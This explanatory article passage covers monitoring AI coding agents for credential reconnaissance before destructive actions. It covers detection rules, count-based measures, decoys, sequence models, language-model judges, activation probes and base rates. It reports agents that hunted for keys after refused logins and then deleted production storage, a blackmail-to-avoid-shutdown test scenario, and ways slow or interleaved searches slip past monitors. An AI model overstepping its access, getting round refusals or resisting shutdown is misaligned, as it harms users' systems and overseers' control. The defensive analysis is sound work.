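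The query is narrower than its description. The description covers private SSH keys, which let a user log in to other computers, but the query's list does not include their usual file names. The nearest entry is `known_hosts`, a list of servers the user has connected to before. The list also omits `.env`, a common name for a project's settings file. The rule would detect access to a token in an unrelated script, like the one Crane describes at PocketOS, only if the script had a listed name. It would also miss a key file opened by another program that the agent started, such as `python3` in the backup example.

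Elastic has adjusted the rule since publishing it in December 2025. In the January 2026 version, the only exception was for Claude opening its own copy of the Windows file `Local State`. Chrome has a file with the same name, which helps protect saved passwords. A later version extends the exception to any AI tool opening a `Local State` file in the folders where many desktop applications keep their data, probably because other desktop AI tools had set off the rule by reading their own settings. That version also covers more tools, including Windsurf and Goose.

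The rule runs every five minutes, so an agent could find a key and use it before anyone receives an alert. A rule on this schedule can help explain a loss or limit further damage, but it would rarely stop a deletion that comes soon after the search.

Google Cloud reports a finding when a local reconnaissance tool runs on a hosted agent, regardless of which files the tool opens. Such a tool might collect network settings or list active processes and mounted file systems. The finding includes the program's full path, its arguments and the affected agent, but not the user's instruction, so Google tells responders to check the agent's settings and logs. Google also refers them to ATT&CK's entry on Active Scanning, an odd match because that technique covers probing a target before breaking in, while this tool is already running inside.

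detection.fyi, a site that republishes detection rules, lists similar rules that fire when `env`, `id`, `whoami` or `which` runs inside a container. A container that only serves web pages has little reason to run any of them, but many companies also put coding agents in containers for safety.

A different rule on detection.fyi covers the destructive step. It fires when a coding agent starts a command that permanently shuts down cloud servers, removes storage containers or deletes user accounts. Its description cites the altered Amazon Q release as an example. This rule needs much less interpretation than one about reading files, but it fires only after the command has started.

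### Recording an event without showing it to anyone

A company may want to record every credential file an agent opens without asking an analyst to look at each one. Elastic's building-block rules allow this by creating alerts that the main alerts page hides by default, according to Elastic's *About building block rules*. An ordinary rule can then search the hidden alerts and raise a visible one when it finds a particular pattern. Elastic's *Choose the right rule type* adds that any type of rule can serve as a building block.

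Suppose one building-block rule records each time an agent opens a credential file, and another records each refused login. Analysts don't see either record. A third, ordinary rule raises a visible alert if both events happen on the same machine within ten minutes and the agent then connects to a service it has never used. Elastic calls the hidden records "alerts" too, although they are closer to leads.

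The noise labels on detection.fyi suggest that a rule may raise fewer false alarms if it requires reconnaissance to be followed by another action. A rule that fires when someone searches for the configuration files of Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, is labelled "High". A rule that fires only when a program reads a Kubernetes access token and then sends a request to Kubernetes is labelled "Low". The second rule ignores many harmless reads because no request follows them. The labels come without measured false alarm rates, though, and may not hold for machines full of coding agents.

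Combining events can also make harmless activity look more serious. Another Elastic rule uses process lineage to collect alerts from AI tools and any programs they started. It rates the result critical, with a risk score of 99, because the activity might come from planted instructions or a malicious add-on. But Elastic warns that software builds, package installations and approved scripts can also trigger the rule. If a harmless alert becomes critical just because an agent was involved, the rule will raise the severity of much of the noise that Fishbein found at Intezer's customers. A second event helps identify harmful sessions only if it is rarer in ordinary ones.

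### Five measures over a window

A window is a stretch of consecutive steps or minutes. Within it, a monitor can count accesses, meaning steps that list a directory, search files or read a file. Five simple measures cover most of what an observer might want to count:

1. Distinct directories: D = the number of different directories among the accesses. Ten reads in one folder count once.
2. Share outside scope: S = (accesses outside scope) ÷ (all accesses).
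3. Weighted reads: R = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ, where wᵢ is the sensitivity of the item in access i. A team has to choose the weights.
4. Credential searches after a refusal: C(k) = the number of credential searches that come at most k steps after a refused login or permission.
5. Rarity: r = −log₁₀ p, where p is the estimated share of the agent's earlier sessions that contained this type of step. A step found in one session out of ten scores 1, and a step found in one out of a hundred scores 2.

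The rarity formula gives an infinite score to a step the agent has never taken, because p is then zero. A common remedy is to add one to both counts, so that p = (c + 1) ÷ (N + 1), where N is the number of earlier sessions and c is how many of them contained the step. With 999 earlier sessions, a new step scores 3.

Security products already use similar measures. One rule on detection.fyi fires when a single cloud resource makes several different read-only discovery requests within ten seconds. Another counts failed requests to GitHub and requires them to cover many different addresses, on the theory that a broken program usually repeats a few requests while an intruder tries many. Neither threshold suits agents particularly well, because an agent can put several cloud requests into one shell command and may try many different addresses when looking for a way around a refusal.

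The simplest rarity rules fire the first time something happens. Elastic's *First Time Python Accessed Sensitive Credential Files* treats a first occurrence as highly suspicious, on the grounds that legitimate Python programs do not typically open such files. That may be true of browser passwords but is doubtful for cloud keys, since Amazon's own Python library looks for them in `~/.aws/credentials` by default. A legitimate backup script could trigger the rule the first time it runs.

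### The measures on two invented sessions

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a shop's staging site cannot log in to its file store and fix it. The user's home directory contains the shop's project folder, `shop`, and two other folders, `prod` and `old-site`. Only `shop` is in scope. Listings, searches, code and documentation have a weight of 1, configuration files 3, and files that contain keys 10.

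| Step | Careful session | Weight | Session that deletes | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists `shop/` | 1 | Lists `shop/` | 1 |
| 2 | Reads `shop/deploy/staging.yml` | 3 | Reads `shop/deploy/staging.yml` | 3 |
| 3 | Tries to log in and is refused | – | Tries to log in and is refused | – |
| 4 | Searches `shop/` for "key" | 1 | Searches `shop/` for "key" | 1 |
| 5 | Reads `shop/config/.env` | 10 | Reads `shop/config/.env` | 10 |
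| 6 | Reads `shop/docs/storage.md` | 1 | Tries again and is refused | – |
| 7 | Reads `shop/src/store.py` | 1 | Searches the home directory for "token" | 1 |
| 8 | Reads `shop/tests/test_store.py` | 1 | Reads `old-site/dns.sh`, which contains a token | 10 |
| 9 | Reads `prod/deploy/storage.yml` | 3 | Reads `shop/src/store.py` | 1 |
| 10 | Reads `prod/docs/volumes.md` | 1 | Reads `shop/deploy/staging.yml` again | 3 |
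| 11 | Corrects a misspelt setting | – | Deletes a storage volume, using the token | – |
| 12 | Logs in | – | Creates an empty volume | – |

The careful agent reads two files in `prod` to check whether production uses the same store, which the other agent never does. A useful warning has to come before step 11, so the window covers the first ten steps. Those steps include nine accesses in the careful session and eight in the other.

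Suppose the agent has 999 earlier sessions. It read production's storage settings in four of them, so that step has p = 5 ÷ 1,000 and a rarity score of 2.3. It read a key from another project in nine, so that step has p = 10 ÷ 1,000 and a rarity score of 2.0. Each step is the rarest in its session.

| Measure | Careful session | Session that deletes |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct directories | 8 | 6 |
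| Share outside scope | 2 of 9 (22%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Weighted reads | 22 | 30 |
| Credential searches within 3 steps of a refusal | 1 | 2 |
| Rarity of the rarest step | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Two of the measures wrongly rank the careful agent's session higher. The careful agent visits more directories because it reads the documentation and checks production. Its rarest step is also rarer, because few sessions in this invented history include such a check. A different history could reverse the rarity ranking, but rarity would still show only that a step is unusual for this agent.

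The directory count also depends on which kind of log is used. The table counts the search of the home directory as one access, as a transcript would. Operating-system records could show the search program entering every folder there, perhaps thousands of them. The session with the deletion would then score far higher, but an honest session in which the agent searched the whole home directory for a database schema would too.

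The share outside scope barely separates the sessions. If the user had allowed the agent to read production's settings, the careful session's share would fall to zero and the measure would work well. But users seldom list the folders an agent may read, and a monitor that treats the project folder as the scope will penalise an agent for checking what else a change might affect.

Weighted reads rank the sessions correctly only because the table gives `old-site/dns.sh` a weight of 10. A monitor that weighted files by name would treat it as an ordinary script and give it 1. The session that deletes would then score 21, just below the careful session's 22. To give the script 10, the monitor would have to scan files for keys before the agent reads them, or examine the output of each read.

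Counting credential searches after a refusal works best here. Both agents search for a key after the first refusal, which is a sensible response to a failed login. Only the second agent searches again after another refusal, at step 7, so a threshold of two would have left some time to act before the deletion four steps later. But an honest agent could also reach two if it searched the project for "key" and then for "password". And if the second agent had read three files between the refusal and its search, the search would have fallen outside the limit of three steps. Raising that limit, k, would catch the search but would also count more searches unrelated to the refusal.

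### Search behaviour as a sign of an intruder

Researchers tried measures like these on people long before companies had AI agents to monitor. In *Modeling User Search Behavior for Masquerade Detection* (2011), Columbia University computer scientists Ben Salem and Stolfo tested whether search behaviour could expose a masquerader, someone using another person's account. They reasoned that people know their own files and search them in a limited, targeted way, while a stranger has to search more widely.

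Eighteen computer science students ran a monitoring program on their own Windows computers for an average of four days. It recorded more than 500,000 events per person. Ben Salem and Stolfo divided the activity into two-minute windows and measured three things in each: how many times any program touched a file, how many actions involved a search tool, and what percentage of actions were folder browsing. They trained a separate model for each student, using only the first 80% of that student's data. The model flagged windows that differed too much from the student's normal behavior.

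To get data on intruders, the researchers gave 60 other volunteers up to 15 minutes with a lab computer that held more than 100,000 files. Each volunteer received one of three stories. In one, they had money problems and a grudge against a coworker, and had to find information on the coworker's computer that they could profit from. In another, their own computer had broken down and they had an urgent project to finish. In the third, they had no particular reason to use the computer and could decide for themselves what to do.

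The models flagged every two-minute window from the would-be thieves and 1.1% of the windows from the computers' owners. A comparison method, based on how often each application ran, caught 90.2% of the thieves' windows but also flagged 42.1% of the owners'. File touches were the most useful of the three search measures. The groups of volunteers differed little in their use of search tools, probably because the thieves knew someone was monitoring them and mostly browsed folders by hand.

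Even a 1.1% false alarm rate would be a nuisance, because eight hours of continuous work contain 240 two-minute windows, and each user would set off between two and three false alarms a day. The rate was 11% to 15% for the users with the least data.

The set-up may also have contributed to the perfect detection rate. The owners used their own computers, while the intruders all used the same lab machine, because none of the students would lend theirs. Ben Salem and Stolfo tried to make the lab machine look like a typical student's computer, but they counted file touches by every program, so a difference in background software could have made the intruders easier to spot.

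### Agents as strangers

An agent resembles the intruder more than the owner, since it usually starts a session without knowing where anything is. A profile of its past sessions would show someone exploring an unfamiliar system. With a project guide that lists the important folders, the agent would have less reason to explore, though it would still have to look inside files.

A second problem with the profile is that the intruder in the experiment was a different person from the owner, with different habits, whereas an agent that obeys instructions planted on a web page still has the same model and the same program around it. Badertdinov and Golubev could recognise agent setups by their behaviour. This might help to detect someone swapping one agent for another, but it would do less to reveal that the usual agent has a new purpose.

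A comparison among the 60 volunteers is more relevant to agents. Ben Salem and Stolfo explain in *On the Design and Execution of Cyber-Security User Studies* that they varied only the volunteers' purpose and kept their knowledge of the computer the same. Each person could take part in only one story, because a second session would have made the files familiar. None of the volunteers knew the computer, but their purpose still affected how much they searched. The thieves touched far more files on average, and the people finishing an urgent project did little browsing.

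This is encouraging, but the honest volunteers had an easier job than most agents. They needed the files for one project, while an agent may have to trace a fault through a dozen folders. Most of the people who had no reason to use the computer left it alone. More importantly, Ben Salem and Stolfo tested their detector on the thieves and the owners. They did not report how often it would flag an honest stranger, which is the false alarm rate that would matter for agents.

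Results on an older dataset suggest that the false-alarm rate could be high. Ben Salem and Stolfo tested a model based on categories of commands on another team's dataset, in which ordinary users' commands had been inserted into other users' records to simulate intrusions. The model caught 94.8% of the inserted blocks but also flagged 60.7% of the legitimate ones. It covered all kinds of commands, and the dataset contained little searching, so the 60.7% figure can't be used as an estimate for agents. But the result shows that a behaviour profile can perform badly when the people it has to catch are also doing ordinary work.

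### Decoy files

A company can also plant files that nobody has a reason to open. In *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection*, Ben Salem (2012) tested decoys such as fake tax returns and medical records. Each contained a hidden marker, and a monitoring program raised an alert when someone read, copied or compressed the file.

She first measured how often owners touched their own decoys by accident. Four groups of 13 students placed decoys on their computers and used them normally for about a week. The groups with 10, 20, 30 and 40 decoys per person had 2, 6, 9 and 24 accidental touches. Decoys in the Downloads folder caused the most false alarms, though most of those came from one person. The music folder came second, probably because media players opened the decoys while scanning for new songs.

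Forty volunteers then played the thief on a lab computer. All touched at least one decoy within ten minutes, 27 of them within the first two. Detection took an average of 3.6 minutes with 10 decoys and between 1.2 and 1.6 minutes with 20 or more. Ben Salem recommended 20 as the best compromise. Location mattered more than content. Volunteers looking for financial information were more likely to open a medical result on the desktop than a financial decoy hidden deeper. When she used decoys to confirm unusual searching, the false positive rate fell from 1.1% to 0.77%.

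The owner of a computer knows which files are decoys, but an agent working for that owner probably doesn't. A text search across a home directory opens every decoy in it, much as the media players did. Telling the agent which files to avoid would reduce accidental openings, but it would also give the list to anyone who took control of the agent.

Ben Salem distinguishes masqueraders, who should not be on the computer at all, from insiders, who have legitimate access. Opening a decoy is already evidence of a masquerader, but it proves little about an insider, so the evidence has to come from what the insider does with the contents. An agent is in the insider's position, so a better decoy for agents would contain a fake key that opens nothing and raises an alert when someone tries to use it.

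A fake key would show when an agent had used a key its task did not provide, the step that turned a failed login into a deletion in the invented session. It would not reveal the agent's purpose, since an honest agent trying to finish its task might use one too. The agent would also have to find the fake before a real one and believe it was real. Agents might ignore a decoy labelled for the wrong service, and a convincing decoy might waste an honest agent's time.

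### Where the measures fail

A slow search can stay below most limits. An agent that opens 60 new directories over two hours averages one per two-minute window. Counting over the whole session would catch this search but also flag long legitimate sessions. Some of the thieves in Ben Salem and Stolfo's experiment mixed their searching with ordinary actions such as checking a news site. Harmless steps between a refusal and a credential search would defeat C(k) in the same way.

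Indexing tools cause both false alarms and missed reconnaissance. A program may open every file in a project to build a search index. If an agent started that program, process lineage attributes thousands of accesses to the agent, and both the directory count and the weighted reads jump. The agent can later search the index without opening the original files, so the same measures record almost nothing. Ben Salem and Stolfo dealt with this by also monitoring access to the index files. Ignoring known indexing programs would reduce the false alarms, but it would also miss anything running under one of their names.

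On a new project, the agent has no history to compare with. Rules that fire on first occurrences will fire repeatedly, while the rarity formula will give new steps low scores. With only four earlier sessions, a new step has p = 1 ÷ 5 and scores 0.7. A team that investigates scores of 2 or more would receive no rarity warnings until it had recorded 99 sessions. The team could use history from other projects, but each project's ordinary folders and tools would then be treated as unusual.

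Migrations trigger nearly all of these rules and measures. Suppose an agent has to move 40 services to another hosting company, and each service has one file of keys. Reading those files alone gives a weighted total of 400, compared with 30 in the session that deleted a volume. The new host may reject the old keys, and the agent would then search for credentials after being refused. The agent may also have good reason to delete the old copies at the end. A monitor would then record heavy reconnaissance followed by deletion, even though the session went as planned.

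A security audit can look even more like an attack, because the user may have asked the agent to find every password in the company's code. One cloud-storage rule on detection.fyi, labelled "High" for noise, describes its pattern as typical of both security scanners and intruders. The audit would score highly on directories and weighted reads, and probably on rarity if the agent seldom does audits. Its share outside scope could be zero if someone had recorded that the audit covered all the code. The other four measures don't use the user's instruction, even though it explains the whole search.

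## Models that judge a whole session

Counts of directories, reads and refused logins leave out the user's instruction and most of the order of the agent's actions. Three kinds of model use more of the session. A sequence model learns which actions usually follow which. A language-model judge checks whether the agent's steps fit the user's instruction. A probe uses the numbers that a language model computes internally as it works. In tests, all three predicted some trouble before it happened, but mostly failed tasks, bad advice or invented misconduct rather than deleted files. They also tended to do worse on sessions unlike the ones used to build them.

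Few studies address early warning. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies published since 2024 and classed nine as mainly about detecting abnormal behaviour. Three of the nine use signals such as repeated calls, and six have a language model interpret the session in context. Only four of the nine describe methods that can work while the agent is still running. The other methods need a completed record, so they could help explain a deletion but not prevent it.

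### Which action usually follows a search

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, build a sequence model from recorded sessions. Their program replaces each message with a label for the activity, such as the name of the tool the agent called. It treats the latest activity as the agent's current state, so every search leads to the same state whatever came before it. It then counts what came next and estimates the probability of each next action:

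P(a after q) = (C(q, a) + 1) ÷ (C(q) + k)

C(q, a) is the number of times action a followed action q, C(q) is the number of times any action followed q, and k is the number of different activities. As in the rarity formula, adding one avoids a probability of zero.

Suppose an agent only searches, edits, deletes and finishes, and its past sessions contain 196 searches. The denominator is then 196 + 4 = 200. The last column gives the surprise of each action, −log₂ P, which is higher for less likely actions.

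| Next action after a search | Times seen | Estimated probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 149 | 75% | 0.4 bits |
| Another search | 39 | 20% | 2.3 bits |
| Finish | 5 | 3% | 5.1 bits |
| Delete | 3 | 2% | 5.6 bits |

Two sessions that start with the same search look identical until the next step. If one agent then edits a file and the other deletes something, an anomaly detector scores the edit at 0.4 bits and the deletion at 5.6. It can score the deletion only after the agent requests it, so it can help prevent the deletion only if it checks requests before they run, rather than reading logs afterwards. Like the rarity measure, it would score some harmless behavior almost as high, such as an agent stopping after a search.

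A forecast is available earlier, at the search itself. The probability that the very next step is a deletion is 2%. To look further ahead, the monitor also needs to know what follows an edit. Suppose the agent searches again after half its edits and finishes after the other half. If h is the probability that a session now at a search will eventually reach a deletion, then:

h = 0.02 + 0.20h + 0.75 × 0.5h

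The three terms cover an immediate deletion, another search, and an edit followed by a search. Solving the equation gives h = 0.02 ÷ 0.425, or about 4.7%.

Both sessions get the same forecast of 4.7%, because the model has only one label for searches. Suppose that 15 of the 196 searches were for credentials, including all three that were immediately followed by a deletion, and that the team gives credential searches their own label. With five activities, the probability that a deletion comes next is (3 + 1) ÷ (15 + 5) = 20% after a credential search and (0 + 1) ÷ (181 + 5) = 0.5% after any other search. The new label improved the forecast far more than a more complex formula could have. But the 20% is based on only three deletions, and one more or one fewer would change it by five percentage points.

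### Predicting failed tasks

Cho and colleagues tested whether such a model could predict which sessions would fail. They gave a classifier each session's surprise scores and other features, such as how often each state occurred and the number of errors. They measured the results by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random failed session above a random successful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best result was 0.941, on a customer-service benchmark for telecoms. On ATBench, their only dataset with safety labels, the classifier scored 0.894.

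Those scores come from finished sessions. For SWE-agent, a program that fixes software issues, the classifier scored 0.784 on whole sessions and 0.722 on the first half. This suggests that much of the signal appears early, although the halfway point of a live session is known only after it ends.

Cho and colleagues also built a simple live monitor with two rules, based on repeated cycles and the number of different states. On SWE-agent, it fired 32% of the way through a run on average and caught 95.5% of the failing runs, and 85.9% of the runs it flagged did fail. But 84.3% of all runs failed, so flagging every run would have been almost as accurate and would have caught every failure. They acknowledge that flagging every run gets a slightly better score when the two measures are combined.

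These figures also imply a false alarm rate. Out of 1,000 runs, 843 would fail, and the monitor would flag 805 of those. For 85.9% of its flags to be correct, it would also have to flag about 132 of the 157 successful runs. Stopping every flagged run would therefore stop about 84% of the successful ones.

Most of these failures were also not destructive. A coding agent that gets stuck fails its task without damaging anything. An agent may also delete a production volume after a dozen ordinary steps with no repeated cycles. Wang and colleagues recommend testing whether a method does what its developers claim. By that standard, only the ATBench result supports a claim about safety, and it does not isolate destructive actions.

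### Forecasting an unsafe state

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) forecasts unsafe situations directly. An expert first chooses yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. For a household agent, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state, and the expert marks the dangerous ones. The program counts transitions between states in recorded runs, much as in the search example. While the agent works, the program calculates the probability that the agent will never reach a dangerous state, and intervenes if that probability falls below a chosen threshold.

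The researchers tried this on simulated household tasks with an agent that used GPT-4o-mini. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

| Intervention | Runs that became unsafe | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the chance of staying safe is below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if it is below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent if it is below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

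The strictest setting prevented nearly all the unsafe behaviour, largely because it stopped the agent from doing its work. Warning the agent instead let it complete about four-fifths as many tasks as it otherwise would have. Warnings are promising for agents that make honest mistakes, since these agents might need only a reminder to check the target.

The researchers also measured how early the warnings came, in a driving simulator that did not use a language model. At a threshold of 30%, the monitor warned before every violation in seven scenarios and raised no false alarms on safe drives. These warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead, so some were too late to be useful. At 70%, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but the monitor also flagged every safe drive. The researchers recorded 30 runs per scenario, but their analysis requires 185 to 1,016 for a statistical guarantee.

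A company could define similar states for a coding agent based on whether it holds a key from outside the project, whether that key works in production and whether a separate backup exists. These states would describe the danger at PocketOS much better than the label "search" does. But someone has to anticipate the danger to choose them, and Crane did not know that his token could delete storage. The forecast also assumes that only the current state matters. If a refused login five steps ago changes what a search is likely to mean, the state has to include the refusal for the model to take it into account.

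### Language-model judges

A language-model judge can assess a session without transition counts. A program gives it the user's instruction, the session so far and usually a set of criteria, and the model judges whether the steps serve the task or are leading to harm. It returns a verdict or a score, often with reasons. Long sessions may need preparation first. The log-analysis survey by Wang, Sun and colleagues describes monitors that split a session into parts, monitors that extract the relevant passages before judging them, and one that assesses each proposed tool call against the user's request and the earlier steps.

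The user's instruction should help most where counts work poorly. A judge given a request for a security audit can connect the agent's search for passwords to that task. If the task is to repair a staging login, the same judge could flag it as possibly unrelated when the agent opens a script from an old website.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether judges can predict misconduct before it occurs. Its 1,000 short written sessions come in pairs that share a task, but the agent has a hidden unethical aim in only one session of each pair. In one example, an agent handling university admissions publishes criteria, adjusts the scoring and discusses which applicants would suit which staff. Each step seems legitimate, but together they prepare a secret preselection of applicants. The researchers cut off each unethical session before its first openly unethical step and asked the judges how it would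 end.

The answers were scored with F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of unethical sessions caught. One of the smallest models scored 0.667, the same score it would get by flagging every session when half of them are unethical.

| Judge | F1 |
|---|---|
| People | 0.907 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 |
| Probe on Llama-3.3-70B | 0.774 |
| Qwen3Guard, three sizes | 0.175 to 0.261 |

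The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers removed annotators who scored below 0.3. GPT-5-mini scored 0.852, but it had also written the sessions. The Qwen3Guard models, which are safety filters trained to recognise harmful text, did much worse than flagging everything would have, probably because the steps they saw contained nothing openly harmful. Such filters would be a poor choice for judging reconnaissance, which also consists of harmless-looking steps.

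The scores in the table are for judges given every step before the openly unethical one. The researchers also tested the judges on only the first 40%, 60% or 80% of those steps, and scores generally improved with more steps. Since sessions had only five to ten steps, the best scores may come just one step before the act. It is unclear how well these judges would do on a coding session with hundreds of tool calls.

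Letting a judge reason before answering usually lowered its F1; Qwen3-30B's fell from 0.796 to 0.588. GPT-5-mini sorted the reasoning models' misses by cause and attributed most of them to trusting formal procedures or assessing each step separately. But a monitor with a lower F1 can be just as useful. Reasoning raised the share of unethical sessions that Qwen3-8B missed from 31.8% to 44.5%, but also greatly reduced its false alarms, which could matter more to a team that monitors thousands of harmless sessions a day.

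Accidents may be harder for these judges to catch than the benchmark suggests. The unethical sessions all have a hidden aim that the early steps serve. The agent at PocketOS, as far as anyone knows, was trying to fix a login. A judge looking for a hidden plan might find none and let the agent continue. A better test for accidents would be whether the agent has checked its target and whether it needs the key it is about to use.

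### Probes on internal activity

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token it processes. Researchers build a probe by training a simple classifier to predict outcomes from the activations in examples whose outcomes they know. The probe then gives each new case a score. It could in principle detect a coming action that the model has not mentioned in its written reasoning. But it needs access to the activations, which companies that use a model through a provider's service usually don't have.

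Probes can detect some ordinary mistakes. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) trained probes to recognise when an agent should call a tool. In a test on 760 held-out episodes from the same dataset as the training examples, the model GPT-OSS 20B failed to call a tool in 343 (34.2%) of the steps that required one, and the probe flagged about 258 of these omissions. A missed call is not destructive, but an agent that fails to look something up may then act on a guess, as the agents at PocketOS and Replit reportedly did.

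Zenity Labs looked for signs of harmful behaviour in activations and presented the results at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. Each of the three experiments it described produced a signal that looked convincing at first.

The researchers gave the same prompts to a normal model and a version deliberately trained to misbehave. They calculated the average difference between the two models' activations, which gave them a direction from "normal" to "misaligned". They classified each new case by which side of the midpoint its activations fell on. This separated the two models perfectly, even on examples not used to calculate the direction.

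The detector failed when the normal model misbehaved. It did not fire when the researchers forced the model to begin an answer with harmful medical, legal or security advice. It also gave no warning before the model acted in a simulated agent task designed to pressure it into misconduct. Zenity Labs concludes that the detector had learned to recognise which model was running, not what the model was doing. Such a detector would not help a company whose agent is an ordinary commercial model.

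For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 500 questions with subtly harmful answers, such as recommending a dangerous multi-day water fast to someone who wants to lose weight. They made a normal model start with the first 15%, 25%, 40% or 55% of the harmful answer and then let it continue. A probe read the activations where the supplied text ended and predicted whether the model would carry on with the harmful advice or correct itself.

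The model corrected itself about 76% of the time, so always predicting a correction would be right that often. The best probe beat this by about five percentage points, with an AUC of 0.80. A test with shuffled labels indicated that the signal was real. But the same activations also revealed the question's topic (medical, legal or security) almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999, and Zenity Labs thinks the probe relied partly on topic. When the researchers trained the probe on one topic and tested it on another, it found no useful signal in five of the six combinations.

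In the third experiment, an AI assistant learns from a company's emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which the assistant could use for blackmail. The researchers had used short stories to find directions in the model's activations for emotions such as desperation and calm, and they measured how closely the assistant's activations matched each one. The match with desperation rose as the situation escalated. Adding the desperation direction to the activations raised the rate of blackmail from about 5% to about 20%.

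Most of the increase in blackmail seems to have come from disturbing the model in any way, rather than from something like desperation. A random direction of the same size raised the blackmail rate to about 17%, and directions for unrelated topics such as cats, weather and geography raised it too.

Another test compared two versions of the story that were identical for the first 12,704 tokens and then diverged because of a later message. The activations matched until the texts diverged, so they could not be used to predict which version would escalate. Any monitor would have the same limit, because none could predict a message that has not arrived yet. A similar limit applies to reconnaissance. If an agent will delete a volume only because its next search turns up a powerful key, its activations before the search can at best indicate a risk.

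Zenity Labs concludes that a detector can warn before an agent acts, but only on data similar to what it learned from. The experiments support this for harmful advice. They are weaker evidence about destructive actions, because most of the tests involve bad advice or blackmail, even though Zenity's post begins with the deletion at PocketOS. Zenity sells security for AI agents, and its advice to have a trusted vendor build detectors from a customer's own sessions fits its business. The failed tests are still useful evidence, particularly because Zenity published its code and others can check them.

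### Moving a monitor to other agents and tasks

Sequence models transferred fairly well between language models. Cho and colleagues used sessions from four models on the same customer-service tasks, and a predictor trained on one model's sessions had an average AUROC of 0.877 on that model and 0.786 on the others. A single map of possible transitions also fitted all four models, which the researchers take as evidence that the tools and tasks shape the order of steps more than the model does. Badertdinov and Golubev could still recognise individual setups by their behaviour. The two findings are compatible because agents can make the same transitions with different frequencies.

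Transition maps worked much worse when moved to different tasks and tools. A map from one dataset covered at most 51% of the steps in sessions from another, and sometimes none. Together with Zenity's results, this suggests that a company might keep its monitor when it switches models but would have to rebuild it for an agent with a different job.

To rebuild it, the company would need examples from its own agents. It can collect thousands of ordinary sessions, but it may have only one or two in which an agent destroyed anything. A sequence model can learn normal behaviour from the ordinary sessions alone, but it will flag anything unusual, including a careful agent's extra checks. A classifier or a probe also needs harmful examples. The company could stage some in a test environment, but a monitor trained on them may learn to recognise the staging, as Zenity's first detector learned to recognise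 the corrupted model.

### Why benchmarks overstate precision

Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are harmful. It depends on the share of all sessions that are harmful, which is far higher in benchmarks than in ordinary use. *PreAct-Bench* therefore also reports each judge's precision for a setting in which 8% of sessions are unethical. The false alarm rates and the precision at 50% in the table are approximate values calculated from the paper's figures.

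| Judge | Unethical sessions missed | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision if 50% are unethical | Precision if 8% are unethical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 13.9% | 14% | 86% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.8% | 7% | 90% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 44.5% | 1% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.8% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Gemma3-27B has the best F1 of the four models and the worst precision when 8% of sessions are unethical. Its error rates are the same in both settings, but at 8% there are more than eleven harmless sessions for every unethical one, so its false alarms outnumber its correct flags.

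GPT-5.4 may still have this problem, even though it flagged no harmless sessions. If it judged 500 of them, its true false alarm rate could be as high as about 0.6%. That would matter if harmful sessions were rarer than that, and destructive ones may well be. The 8% figure is only a stand-in because it comes from studies of users' malicious requests, not of agents' actions.

Monitors can also have much higher false alarm rates. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites earlier research on formal monitors, which check recorded sessions against precisely written rules. The monitors caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. At that rate, a company with 1,000 harmless sessions a day would get about 293 false alarms daily, even if the monitor had shown high precision on a test set with many attacks.

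## How much a reconnaissance signal should count

A broad search by an agent should barely change the estimated risk, because ordinary agents often search broadly and few sessions end in destruction. If 1 session in 10,000 is destructive, a broad search might raise the chance to about 1 in 6,700, which is enough to justify logging the search but not having a person review it. Reading a key that the task does not require is stronger evidence. If the agent then uses the key on a production system after a refusal, stopping it may be justified. These judgements depend on the base rate, how much more common each signal is in destructive sessions, and the downsides of responding.

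### Bayes' rule in odds form

Someone who sees a signal wants to know how many of the sessions that contain it end destructively. Bayes' rule answers this, and it is easiest to use with odds, the number of destructive sessions for each session that is not destructive:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of destructive sessions that contain the signal, divided by the share of other sessions that contain it. If 1 session in 10,000 is destructive, the odds start at 1 to 9,999. A signal with a ratio of 2 raises them to 2 to 9,999, or about 1 in 5,000.

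A signal that is common in harmless sessions cannot have a high likelihood ratio. If 60% of harmless sessions contain a broad search, the ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, even if every destructive session contains one too. Counting broad searches more accurately would not raise this limit, so a monitor would have to look for something narrower. To raise the estimated chance that a session is destructive from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2, a signal needs a ratio of 9,999, so it can appear in at most about 1 in 10,000 harmless sessions.

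### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied this reasoning to software that watches for intruders. He begins with a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 and a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the test wrongly flags 1% of the much larger healthy population. Ignoring how rare the disease is when interpreting the result is called the base-rate fallacy.

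Axelsson then imagines a small office whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions occur each day, and each affects ten records. If every ten records count as one event, two of the day's 100,000 events are intrusions. If the software catches both and falsely flags 1 harmless event in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are right. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, the share falls to 58%. But if it catches every intrusion and falsely flags 1 harmless event in 1,000, there are about 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of alarms are right. The false alarm rate therefore matters much more than the detection rate. Axelsson also reviewed published results for detection systems, and several had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than his target.

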